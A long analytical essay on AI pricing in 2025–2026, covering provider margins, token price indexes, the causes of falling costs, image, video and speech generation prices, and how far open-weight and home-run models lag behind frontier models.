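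OpenAI's accounts for 2025 look much worse. Revenue was $13.07 billion, costs were $34 billion and the operating loss was $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The figures come from a leaked financial statement that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned, but that spending includes training new models and serving ChatGPT's free users, so it doesn't show the margin on API requests.

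### Whether investors subsidise the price

Some critics argue that AI is cheap only because investors cover the losses. OpenAI's accounts partly support this, since its revenue covered only 38% of its costs in 2025. Anthropic earned less than 70 cents per dollar spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

The subsidy argument fits Anthropic less well in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year. Investors were therefore not paying for most of its customers' tokens. Google, which is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers of compute, could still be subsidizing it by charging it less than other customers. Anthropic's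 accounts would show this only as a lower cost.

The evidence suggests that API tokens sell for well above the cost of serving them. Investors have mainly paid for research, new models, growth and free users. API customers may still benefit from that spending, because prices might have to be higher if current sales had to pay for the next model straight away.

Subscriptions work differently because the fee is fixed while use varies. They provided 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, and usage charges provided the other 79%. If serving costs 15% of the API price, a subscriber paying $100 a month can use about $667 worth of tokens at API prices before Anthropic loses money. Willison's $110.42 of tokens in one day would have cost about $17 to serve, so Anthropic would start to lose money on the seventh such day of the month.

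Whether subscriptions as a whole make money depends on how many people use them that heavily, which the revenue figures don't show. Anthropic limits its exposure to the heaviest business users by charging companies on its self-service enterprise plan for each seat, plus API rates for what they use.

### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna gives a rough idea of the model's margin. If the new price still covered the cost of serving at the time of the cut, the old margin must have been at least 80%. Otherwise, OpenAI chose to sell Luna at a loss. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the new price was below those of some Chinese open-weight models (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*).

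Roytburg reports that Anthropic announced its own cuts in August. The company has also lowered prices when releasing new versions. Sacra lists Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, a fifth less.

Two indexes track buyers' average spending per token. One, from Ramp, covers American businesses' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. The other, from the data company Silicon Data, covers a wider range of models and weights them by volume. The October figures are from *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026).

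| Index and date | Peak per million tokens | Later price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, September | $1.15 in March | $0.68 | 41% |
| Ramp, October | $1.22 in late February | about $0.63 | 48% |
| Silicon Data, October | $2.07 in late May | about $0.95 | 54% |

The two Ramp peaks come from different news reports, and Ramp may have revised its series between them. Both indexes fell sharply within months, but neither tracks a fixed product or level of capability, so they can fall even if no provider changes a price.

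Average prices fell partly because buyers switched to cheaper models. In Ramp's data, frontier models' share of use fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. That shift alone would lower the average price by only 15%, even if all other tokens were free. Between August 1 and early September, the average price fell 38% at OpenAI, to 48 cents, and 22% at Anthropic, to 90 cents. Phillips also mentions customers moving to open-weight models. This could affect Silicon Data's index, but it can't directly explain the fall in Ramp's, which excludes those models.

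Cached input also lowers the average price per token. Chris Clark, a co-founder of OpenRouter, told Phillips that long agent sessions contribute to the decline because much of their input comes from the cache. The 30-step agent task on GPT-6.2 Astra used 1.19 million tokens and cost $1.72, or $1.45 per million. The 60-step task used 4.17 million tokens and cost $4.08, or $0.98 per million, which is a third less per token at the same list prices.

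Anthropic's accounts suggest that such changes in use matter a lot. The $600 million it lost to price reductions and discounts was about 3% of what its third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been, far less than the 22% fall in Ramp's average. The comparison is rough, because some cuts applied for only part of the quarter and Ramp's customers may not be typical.

Competition still seems to limit what providers can charge. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Roytburg that Anthropic probably has some pricing power, since its customers have paid nearly twice OpenAI's average price all year. But that advantage was shrinking as OpenAI gained a larger share of tokens. Kharazian also told Phillips that a new model can move billions of dollars of business from one provider to another within a month.

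### Dearer chips and cheaper tokens

While token prices fell in 2026, the price of renting AI chips rose. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, concludes that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge, and by a growing amount. The two price trends alone can't establish this, because the margin also depends on how many tokens a chip produces:

margin = 1 − (hourly cost of a chip / tokens per chip-hour) / price per token

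Suppose a provider rents chips for $2 an hour each, gets 10 million tokens an hour from each chip and charges $1.20 per million tokens. Its cost is 20 cents per million and its margin is 83%. If the rent rises to $3 and the token price halves to 60 cents, the margin falls to 50%. But if each chip also produces three times as many tokens, the cost drops to 10 cents per million and the margin returns to 83%. Serving software has quickly improved output on the same chips, so a large rise in tokens per chip is plausible.

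Analysts at SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's inference revenue per megawatt of computing capacity rose from about $16 million last year to more than $60 million, 许 reports. Prices for a given level of capability fell over the same period.

A comparison with open-weight models also suggests that the average token still sells for well above its serving cost. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of serving DeepSeek V4 Pro in agent sessions at 1.1 cents per million tokens on Nvidia's GB300 chips, and Ramp's average price in October was about 63 cents. If the tokens in Ramp's index cost ten times as much to serve as DeepSeek's, the margin would still be 83%. This comparison is rough because SemiAnalysis assumes that the provider owns its chips and keeps them busy, and Ramp's customers may use less cached input than those sessions did.

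Rising chip rents also affect providers unequally. A company with a long contract keeps paying the agreed rate, whereas one that suddenly needs more chips pays the current price. Anthropic was heavily exposed because short-term contracts made up about half of its compute spending in the third quarter. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes payments in shares and the donation charges, fell from 19% to 15%, so higher rents reduced its profits on that measure but didn't eliminate them.

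Higher chip rents also move profit from companies that sell tokens to companies that own chips. Because developers rent chips for training too, rents can rise without more demand for inference.

Long contracts protect a provider from rising rents but create a different risk. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, most of it on compute, according to Rijo. Most of its revenue depends on use, and customers have not committed to much of it, according to a warning in the filing quoted in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). If demand falls short, Anthropic will still have to pay for chips it isn't using. Serving another request would then add very little cost, giving it a strong reason to cut prices.

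### Dividing the decline into factors

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effects of competition, hardware and algorithms. They assume that hosts of open-weight models have little room to cut margins, so the fall in those models' prices reflects technical progress. If prices across the whole market fall faster, they attribute the difference to competition. They then divide the rate of decline in open-weight prices by an estimate of hardware progress and attribute what remains to algorithms.

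The table applies this method to the cost of reaching a given score, using models on the cost-performance frontier. The numbers are factors per year.

| | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 11.7 | 5.3 |
| Open-weight models | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Competition (all ÷ open-weight) | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithms (open-weight ÷ hardware) | 3.3 | 3.2 |

The three factors multiply to give the total, so their shares have to be calculated using logarithms. On AIME, algorithms account for 48% of the decline, competition for 37% and hardware for 15%. On GPQA Diamond, the shares are 70%, 9% and 21%.

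The paper describes competition as the rate for closed models divided by the rate for open-weight ones, but its tables give no separate rate for closed models. The first row of this table includes both kinds. Prices for models that scored between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond provide some other evidence for a competition effect, because they dropped suddenly across the market but not among open-weight models.

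Competition can't lower prices indefinitely unless costs fall too. A provider with an 85% margin could cut its price 6.7-fold before it reached the cost of serving. At the AIME rate of decline, 2.5-fold a year, that would take about two years.

### How far the division can be trusted

The hardware factor appears to contain an error. Gundlach and colleagues read their source as reporting a 30% annual fall in cost, which gives a factor of 1 / 0.70, or 1.43. But the source, by Robi Rahman at Epoch AI, is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*. A 30% gain in performance per dollar gives a factor of 1.3, equivalent to a 23% fall in cost. Correcting this raises the algorithms factor from about 3.3 to 3.6 on AIME and from 3.2 to 3.5 on GPQA Diamond.

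The choice of models matters much more. The method can also use every model in the data instead of only those on the frontier:

| Version | AIME: competition | AIME: algorithms | GPQA: competition | GPQA: algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, hardware 1.43 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Frontier models, hardware 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| All models, hardware 1.43 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 0.85 |

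In the last row, competition becomes the largest factor on both tests. The 0.85 would mean that algorithms got worse, which is hard to believe. Many of the additional models probably had other aims, so the frontier models are a better guide to technical progress. Still, the ranking of the factors depends on which models are included.

The estimates are also imprecise. For AIME, the 90% interval is 5.3 to 25.9 for all models and 1.9 to 11.3 for open-weight ones. If the two estimates were independent, the competition factor could be from about 0.8 to 8 on AIME and from 0.4 to 3.4 on GPQA Diamond. The samples overlap, so the true intervals may be narrower, but neither benchmark clearly shows that competition had any effect.

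Open-weight hosts may also earn a margin. A constant margin would not affect the estimated rate, but a shrinking one would make competition look like technical progress. Suppose hosts charged twice their cost at the start of the 19-month period and 1.2 times their cost at the end. That alone would lower prices by a factor of 1.38 a year. Correcting for it would reduce the algorithms factor on AIME from 3.3 to 2.4.

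"Algorithms" is also a broad label that covers smaller models, better training data, distillation, and serving software such as batching and lower-precision numbers. Some of those savings depend on new chips. The hardware factor measures only computing power per dollar, so it misses much of the GB200's 7- to 20-fold cost advantage over the H100 on DeepSeek R1. If hosts had passed that gain on to customers, the division would count most of it as algorithmic progress.

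The earlier post avoids the hardware problem by comparing the prices of older and newer models at about the same time, when hosts could use the same chips for all of them. It covers open-weight models and a different test, MMLU-Pro. Using regressions, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithms reduced prices 3- to 4-fold a year. When they instead followed the cheapest models in each band of scores, the estimate was about 12-fold a year. The lower estimates agree with the paper's, and the higher one shows how much the result depends on the method.

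Gundlach and colleagues also compare their estimate of about threefold a year with *Intelligence per Watt*, a 2025 study of models that run on local hardware. It found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025, after allowing for hardware. Gundlach and colleagues call the two results similar, but 3.1-fold over two years is only 1.76-fold a year, so the study doesn't support a threefold annual rate. The two measures need not match, since one concerns energy use on local hardware and the other concerns prices from online providers.

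Du divides the cost reduction differently, attributing −0.9% to chips and 103.7% to a residual, which Du explains as software and model design. But a residual contains everything the calculation leaves out, and because Du measures prices instead of providers' costs, shrinking margins would also be part of it.

Elsewhere in the paper, Du identifies May 2024 as the point when competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. That month, OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, and DeepSeek entered the market with a model at $0.14. OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% over the three years to early 2026.

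The statistical evidence for that turning point is weak. Du tested many possible dates and chose the one with the strongest break, so the reported *p*-value of 0.005 is too small. Only 16 of the 60 prices come from before that date. A break in prices also can't show whether competition or technology caused it, because GPT-4o was both a cheaper rival to existing models and a new model that may have cost less to run.

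## Image, audio and video generation

Most of the estimates so far are for text. Image, speech and video models have also become much cheaper for a given quality, but the evidence is thinner because providers bill for them in different units and there is no correct answer to score a picture against.

### Billing units

Providers usually charge per image for image generation and per second for video generation. Providers of synthetic speech mostly charge per million characters of text, and transcription services charge per minute or hour of recording.

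Some image models write a picture as a series of tokens, and OpenAI bills for these tokens. OpenAI's *GPT Image 1.5* page lists image output at $32 per million tokens. It gives a price of 0.9 cents for a small square image at the low quality setting, which works out to about 280 tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* of about September 2026 gives a price of 13.3 cents for the same image at the high setting, which is roughly 4,200 tokens at OpenAI's rate. The price of an image from one model can therefore vary about 15-fold with the quality setting.

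### Ratings from pairs of images

Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena* explains that image quality is harder to compare than text quality because people differ in how they want images to look. The usual solution is to show people two images made from the same prompt, without naming the models, and ask which they prefer. A statistical model then finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. The chance that voters prefer A to B is

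*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

Here *R*_A and *R*_B are the two models' ratings. A 100-point lead means A wins 64% of the time, and a 200-point lead means 76%.

Only the differences between ratings matter, so each site has to fix one model's rating as a reference point. Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* sets the open-weight model FLUX.2 [dev] at 1000. Ratings from different dates can therefore differ even when the models have not changed. Between the June and September 2026 editions of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, GPT Image 2 fell from 1339 to 1171 and GPT Image 1.5 fell from 1265 to 1105, so the gap between them only narrowed from 74 points to 66.

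Changing the prompts can also change the rating gaps between models. Suppose an old model wins 40% of its comparisons with a new one on simple prompts and 10% on difficult ones. With equal numbers of each, it wins 25% overall and its rating is 191 points below the new model's. Without the simple prompts, the gap grows to 382 points. Artificial Analysis replaces some prompts every month and retires those that no longer separate strong models from weak ones. The voting site Arena found that removing about 15% of its prompts, such as requests for a written CV, raised the ratings of strong models and lowered those of weak ones.

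An overall rating also hides differences between uses. In January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall on Arena but 6th for portraits, so a portrait studio and a packaging designer would disagree about which cheaper models could replace it.

### The price of an older model's images

The threshold method, which follows the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, still works if all the ratings come from the same leaderboard on the same date. The table uses the September 2026 ratings and lists prices per 1,000 images.

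| Model to match | Rating | Release and price | Cheapest match, September 2026 | Total fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 776 | September 2023, $40 | Infinity 8B (874), $1.70 | 23.5-fold | 2.9-fold |
| GPT Image 1, high | 1010 | April 2025, $167 | Muse Image (1112), $10 | 16.7-fold | 7.3-fold |
| GPT Image 1.5, high | 1105 | December 2025, $133 | Muse Image (1112), $10 | 13.3-fold | 32-fold |

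For DALL·E 3, ln(40 / 1.70) is 3.16. Dividing by three years gives 1.05 a year in logs, and *e*^1.05 is 2.9.

The calculation assumes that the older models cost the same at launch as they did in September 2026. This seems reasonable for OpenAI's models. DALL·E 3 HD cost $80 per 1,000 images when the Artificial Analysis arena opened in 2024, according to the news article *Image Generators in the Arena*, and was still the same price in 2026.

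Each row relies on only two prices, so the yearly rates are rough. The last row covers nine months and mainly reflects the arrival of Muse Image, a Meta model. The rates also depend on how strictly a buyer defines a match. FLUX.2 [dev] Flash costs $5 and is rated 26 points below GPT Image 1, so voters would prefer it about 46% of the time. Accepting it as a match would raise the rate in the second row from 7.3-fold to 12-fold a year.

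Most of the fall in the price of matching DALL·E 3's quality came early. Playground v2.5, an open-weight model with the same rating as DALL·E 3, already cost $5.13 per 1,000 images in 2024. Infinity 8B came out in February 2025, and no later model on the September 2026 list matches DALL·E 3 for less than $1.70. Emberson and Roodman found a similar slowdown for text. Playground v2.5 was listed at $80 by September 2026, so a buyer who needed that model could have ended up paying almost 16 times as much.

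The best images have not become cheaper in the same way. The top model in September, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, cost $211 per 1,000 images at its maximum setting, more than GPT Image 1 had cost at its high setting. Muse Image cost about $10 per 1,000, and its rating implies that voters would choose it over Sunburst 38% of the time. For some uses, lower settings may reduce quality only slightly. Sunburst led Arena's ranking for art prompts in late November at a median cost of 4 cents an image, compared with 21 cents at the maximum setting (Arena, 2026).

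### Video

Sora 2 Pro, which OpenAI released in September 2025, cost $30 per minute of video with sound. It had a rating of 1072 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* around June 2026. The table shows successively cheaper models that appear to match it.

| Release date | Model | Rating in June 2026 | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Sora 2 Pro | 1072 | $30.00 |
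| December 2025 | Sora 2 (December) | 1080 | $6.00 |
| January 2026 | Grok Imagine Video | 1078 | $4.20 |
| October 2026 | Pika H3 Flex | not yet released | $2.10 |

The last match requires linking two leaderboards. In June, Sora 2 Pro was 21 points below Kling 3.0 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, from about November, sets Kling 3.0 Pro at 1000 and puts Pika H3 Flex at 1124. If the gap between Sora and Kling stayed the same, Pika is about 145 points ahead of Sora 2 Pro, a lead large enough that a moderate change in prompts would not reverse it.

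The price therefore fell at least 14-fold in about 14 months, or roughly 10-fold a year. It may have fallen further, because the November list covers only open-weight models. As with images, most of the drop came early, with the price falling sevenfold in the first four months and twofold in the next ten.

There is too little evidence to extend this rate back to 2024. Arena still ranks older video models such as the first Sora and Veo 2 but lacks enough cost data for them. Most video models at that time also produced silent clips, which Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* ranks separately from videos with sound.

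Some of the best video models cost far less than others. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, a ranking of models that animate a still image, the top seven models in about October 2026 had ratings within 19 points of one another, but their prices ranged from $2.55 to $34.12 a minute. The cheapest and the most expensive had the same rating. Google's Veo 3.1 cost $24 a minute and was rated about 110 points lower than both, so a buyer could get higher-rated video for about a tenth of its price.

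Arena (2026) shows the same pattern in its December 1 ranking. The leader, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, had a median cost of 70 cents per video, while Veo 3.1 with sound cost $3.20 and ranked 15th. But the two sites' prices can't be compared directly. Arena lists Sora 2 Pro at 80 cents per video, which would buy only 1.6 seconds at Artificial Analysis' $30 a minute, so the prices must be for different settings.

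### Length, resolution and sound

At a flat rate per second, doubling a clip's length doubles its price. The computation can more than double, because many video models compare every part of a clip with every other part, so a clip twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. Producers can avoid this by joining short clips, though characters and scenery may then change between shots.

Failed takes also add to the cost of a video. A 30-second advertisement made from three 10-second clips, with five takes of each, requires two and a half minutes of generated video. At the October prices, that would cost $6.38 with the cheapest of the top seven models and $85.30 with the most expensive.

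A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame. Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* listed Seedance 2.0 at $9.07 a minute for 720p around August. In October, it listed a Seedance 2.0 entry without the 720p label at $22.45, about two and a half times as much. This is probably the 1080p price. Kling charged a much smaller premium for 1080p. In June, its 1080p Pro version cost $20.16 a minute and its 720p Standard version cost $15.12, and their ratings differed by only 6 points.

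Part of the fall in video prices may come from lower resolution. The cheapest of the top seven models in October, FLUX 3 Max, was rated at 720p. Voters see each video at the resolution the model produced, so the ratings partly reflect resolution, but a buyer who needs 1080p for a large screen may care more about it than the voters do.

Recent video models often include sound at a price that once covered only silent video. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* notes that Grok Imagine cost $4.20 a minute with sound, the same as Kling 2.5 Turbo without it. An index of prices per minute would show no change between the two, although Grok Imagine's buyers no longer need a separate soundtrack.

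### Speech, transcription and music

Speech prices vary widely at any one date. OfflineTTS's *TTS Arena Leaderboard 2026* (2026), which copies the May 2026 rankings, lists Eleven v3 at $100 per million characters with a rating of 1178, and the top-rated model, Inworld's Realtime TTS 1.5 Max, at $35 with a rating of 1210. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* lists Kokoro, a small open-weight model, at 65 cents with a rating of 1066. Reading a 500,000-character novel aloud would cost $50 with Eleven v3, $17.50 with Inworld's model and 33 cents with Kokoro.

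These figures show how much a buyer can save by switching, but not how quickly prices fell. Measuring the decline would require an older model's launch price and its rating alongside current models. There is even less evidence on music. Services such as Suno have mainly sold monthly subscriptions, and the fee alone doesn't give the price of a song, let alone one of fixed quality.

Transcription quality is easier to measure because each recording has a correct transcript to compare against. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. An analyst can fix a rate, such as 5%, and track the lowest price per hour of audio among the systems that achieve it.

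The OECD's price data use this measure for transcription. For images and speech, they use preference ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling can make an old model's quality appear to change. If the OECD sets the lowest-rated model at 0 and the highest at 1, DALL·E 3 scores 0.43 on the September 2026 image ratings, which run from 455 to 1195. If Midjourney v6, at 874, were still the highest-rated model, DALL·E 3 would score 0.77. A quality-adjusted index has to allow for such shifts, or it will record a decline in the quality of an old model's images when better models are released.

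The OECD also averages each model's price across all providers that offer it, instead of taking the lowest. Its overall index, which fell 80% in about two years, therefore reflects typical listed prices and should fall more slowly than the threshold estimates for images and video.

### Cheaper diffusion

Most image and video generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove some of it at each step until a picture remains. Each step is a full run of the model, so

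cost of an image = number of steps × cost per step

Image generators can reduce the computation in each step by working on a compressed version of the picture. The first Stable Diffusion models shrink a 512 × 512 image to a grid of 64 × 64 positions with four numbers at each. That is 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432, a 48-fold reduction. A separate decoder runs once at the end to turn the finished grid into pixels. The savings are even larger in layers that compare every position with every other, because a grid with 64 times fewer positions needs 4,096 times fewer comparisons. Video models usually compress time as well, for example by storing four frames as one.

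Developers can also reduce the number of steps through distillation. Here the student learns to make in one step the change that its teacher makes in several. Halving the steps three times takes a model from 32 steps to 4 and removes almost 90% of the work. The September image leaderboard lists several models alongside faster versions, many of them distilled in this way:

| Original | Rating and price | Faster version | Rating and price | Price ratio |
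|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 | 677, $9.00 | SDXL Lightning | 719, $1.90 | 4.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 839, $65.00 | Large Turbo | 828, $40.00 | 1.6 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 1000, $12.00 | Flash | 984, $5.00 | 2.4 |
| Ideogram 4.0 (Quality) | 1011, $100.00 | Instant | 983, $7.50 | 13.3 |

Three of the faster versions lost between 11 and 28 points, and SDXL Lightning gained 42. The price ratios don't cleanly measure the technical saving, because some of the originals and their faster versions are sold by different companies, whose margins may differ. Distilled models also often produce less varied pictures from the same prompt, and the ratings may miss this because a voter who sees only one picture from each model can't notice it.

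Many of the model's intermediate results barely change from one step to the next, so the software can cache and reuse them instead of calculating them again. If a model takes 30 steps and does the full calculation on every third step and a tenth of it on the others, the total is 10 + 20 × 0.1, or 12 full steps, which is 60% less computation. Reusing too much blurs detail or distorts movement. Caching also helps less after distillation, because a model that takes only four steps changes the picture a lot at each one. The savings from the two techniques therefore can't simply be multiplied together.

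## How long frontier capability takes to become cheap or run at home

The price of matching a frontier model falls fastest soon after its release, so a buyer who can't afford the newest model may not have to wait long. The wait, or lag, depends on what the buyer needs. The cheap-hosted lag lasts until a provider sells a matching model at a small fraction of the frontier model's price, the open-weight lag until anyone can download a matching model, and the home lag until one runs on a single consumer graphics card or a laptop.

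### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, and GPT-5.6 Luna eleven weeks later, at a fifth of the token price. Luna beat GPT-5.5 in 9 of Kaliaperumal's 23 comparisons. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gives 39 results for both models, and Luna is ahead on 15, nearly the same share. A cheaper hosted model therefore took at most eleven weeks to match GPT-5.5 on those 15 tests, and longer on the other 24.

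| Test | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD (computer-aided design) | 63.1% | 44.4% |
| HealthBench Professional | 55.7% | 49.5% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long professional tasks) | 50.3% | 46.9% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 58.5% | 72.5% |
| Recall from 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 41.3% | 81.5% |

A buyer who accepts scores up to two points lower would count 23 of the 39 as matches. Luna's weakness with long documents is narrower than the last row suggests. On GraphWalks, a test of tracing connections through a long list, Luna scored 81.3% at 256,000 tokens, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.5.

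The lag also depends on how much cheaper the matching model has to be. OpenAI estimated that Luna came close to GPT-5.5's best performance on web-browsing and computer-use tasks at a little under half the cost, a smaller saving than the token prices imply. Three weeks later, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) then compared Luna with frontier models from a year earlier and put its cost per task at about 6% of theirs. Measured with Luna, the lag is therefore eleven weeks for a match on some tests at a fifth of the token price, or about a year for a broader match at a much lower cost.

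### Open-weight models

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the time between the public release of a model's weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which rates old and new models on the same scale.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
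|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Moonshot had promised Kimi K3's weights for the end of July 2026. A 95-day lag would put the release of the closed model it matched in late April, so that model was probably GPT-5.5. If so, open weights took only about three weeks longer to match GPT-5.5 than Luna, which matched it on some tests in eleven weeks.

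The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. If record-setting open-weight models came out every 90 days and each was 64 days behind at release, the average lag over time would be 109 days.

The count also depends on release dates, and sources sometimes disagree about them. Raschka's count of Ergo's lag behind Claude Fable 5 implies that Fable 5 came out on June 9. Kaliaperumal gives July 1, which would shorten Ergo's lag at release from 175 days to 153.

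*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in an October 2025 study. The average gap was 8 points. But Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months.

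Part of this difference may come from how analysts choose the date they measure the lag from. Models rarely have identical scores, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 describes three ways to deal with this: use the closed model that scores just above the open one, use the one just below, or fit a smooth line. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, an open model released on April 20, 2026, at 151.6. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November. The lag is 5.0 months counting from Gemini, 8.4 months counting from GPT-5, and 6.8 months using a straight line between the two.

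The scores are uncertain too. Kimi K2.6's interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The average lag across several models is more reliable than the lag for any one of them.

### The same model on different tests

Changing the test can more than triple the measured lag. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The cyber results in the table come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tests hacking skills with 70 short tasks and several simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step.

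| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 3.4 months | 2.2 months |
| Short cyber tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| Simulated networks | just under 7 months | more than 7 months |

The 2.2-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro also depends on which model it is compared with. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-priced closed model that was not Anthropic's best at release, so it was still behind the frontier of two months earlier.

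Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones on longer tasks. AISI's December update, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new networks. The lag to the release of Kimi's weights was about five months, compared with 64 days on the Progress Index, though AISI considers its network results weaker evidence because it has few networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag for GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives about seven months for a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

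Benchmarks with public questions may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. The difference could come from public questions leaking into training data, but the private benchmarks may also test different skills.

An open-weight model can cost much less than the closed model it matches. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. Gundlach and colleagues found that by November 2025, open-weight models made up much of the low-cost and middle parts of the cost-performance frontier on GPQA Diamond, while closed models made up most of the top.

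The saving is not automatic, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

### One graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was six months on the Intelligence Index, seven on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and twelve on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI warned that the lag in ordinary use may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, and the longer lag on LMArena fits that warning.

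Epoch AI's index allows a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, is the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that fits on an RTX 5090 when quantized to 4 bits. Epoch AI scores the hosted version at 144.9, between Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) and o3 (April 2025). If the downloadable version performs as well, this level of capability took ten to eleven months to reach home hardware, which is still within the 2025 range. If that range also holds for GPT-5.5, a model that matches it would first run at home between October 2026 and April 2027.

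Phones are further behind. The investor Tunguz reports that a version of Google's Gemma 4 that runs on a phone matched GPT-4o after 23 months. The comparison uses only HumanEval, an old programming test, so it doesn't show that the phone model could replace GPT-4o in general.

### Fitting a model into memory

The memory a model's parameters need, in bytes, is

parameters × bits per parameter / 8

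Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model from April 2025, has about 33 billion parameters. They take up 66 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 16.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each, though a 4-bit file is about 18.6 gigabytes in practice because it also stores scaling factors. The key-value cache takes another 262 kilobytes per token.

| | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 66.0 GB | 18.6 GB |
| Cache for 32,000 tokens | 8.4 GB | 8.4 GB |
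| Total | 74.4 GB | 27.0 GB |
| RTX 5090 cards needed, at 32 GB each | 3 | 1 |

The 4-bit version with this much text doesn't fit on the older RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes of memory. The hardware site The AI Bench agrees, and adds that a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits is too big for either card.

Memory speed limits how fast the model writes for a single user. The RTX 5090 can read about 1.8 terabytes a second, which allows at most 96 tokens per second at the start of a conversation and 66 when the cache is full. Real software is slower. An answer with 4,000 reasoning tokens and 500 visible ones would take at least 47 seconds.

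Reviews often quote much higher speeds. Intelligibberish's *Open-Weight LLM Showdown* (2026) gives 5,841 tokens per second for the RTX 5090, in total across eight simultaneous requests. Eight users of Qwen3 32B could get at most about 770 tokens per second combined, so the higher figure must come from a much smaller model or include prompt tokens.

Qwen3 32B scored 66.8% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data. GPT-4o, released a year before it, scored 49%, and o1, released five months before it, scored 75%. A 4-bit version of Qwen3 32B may score slightly lower.

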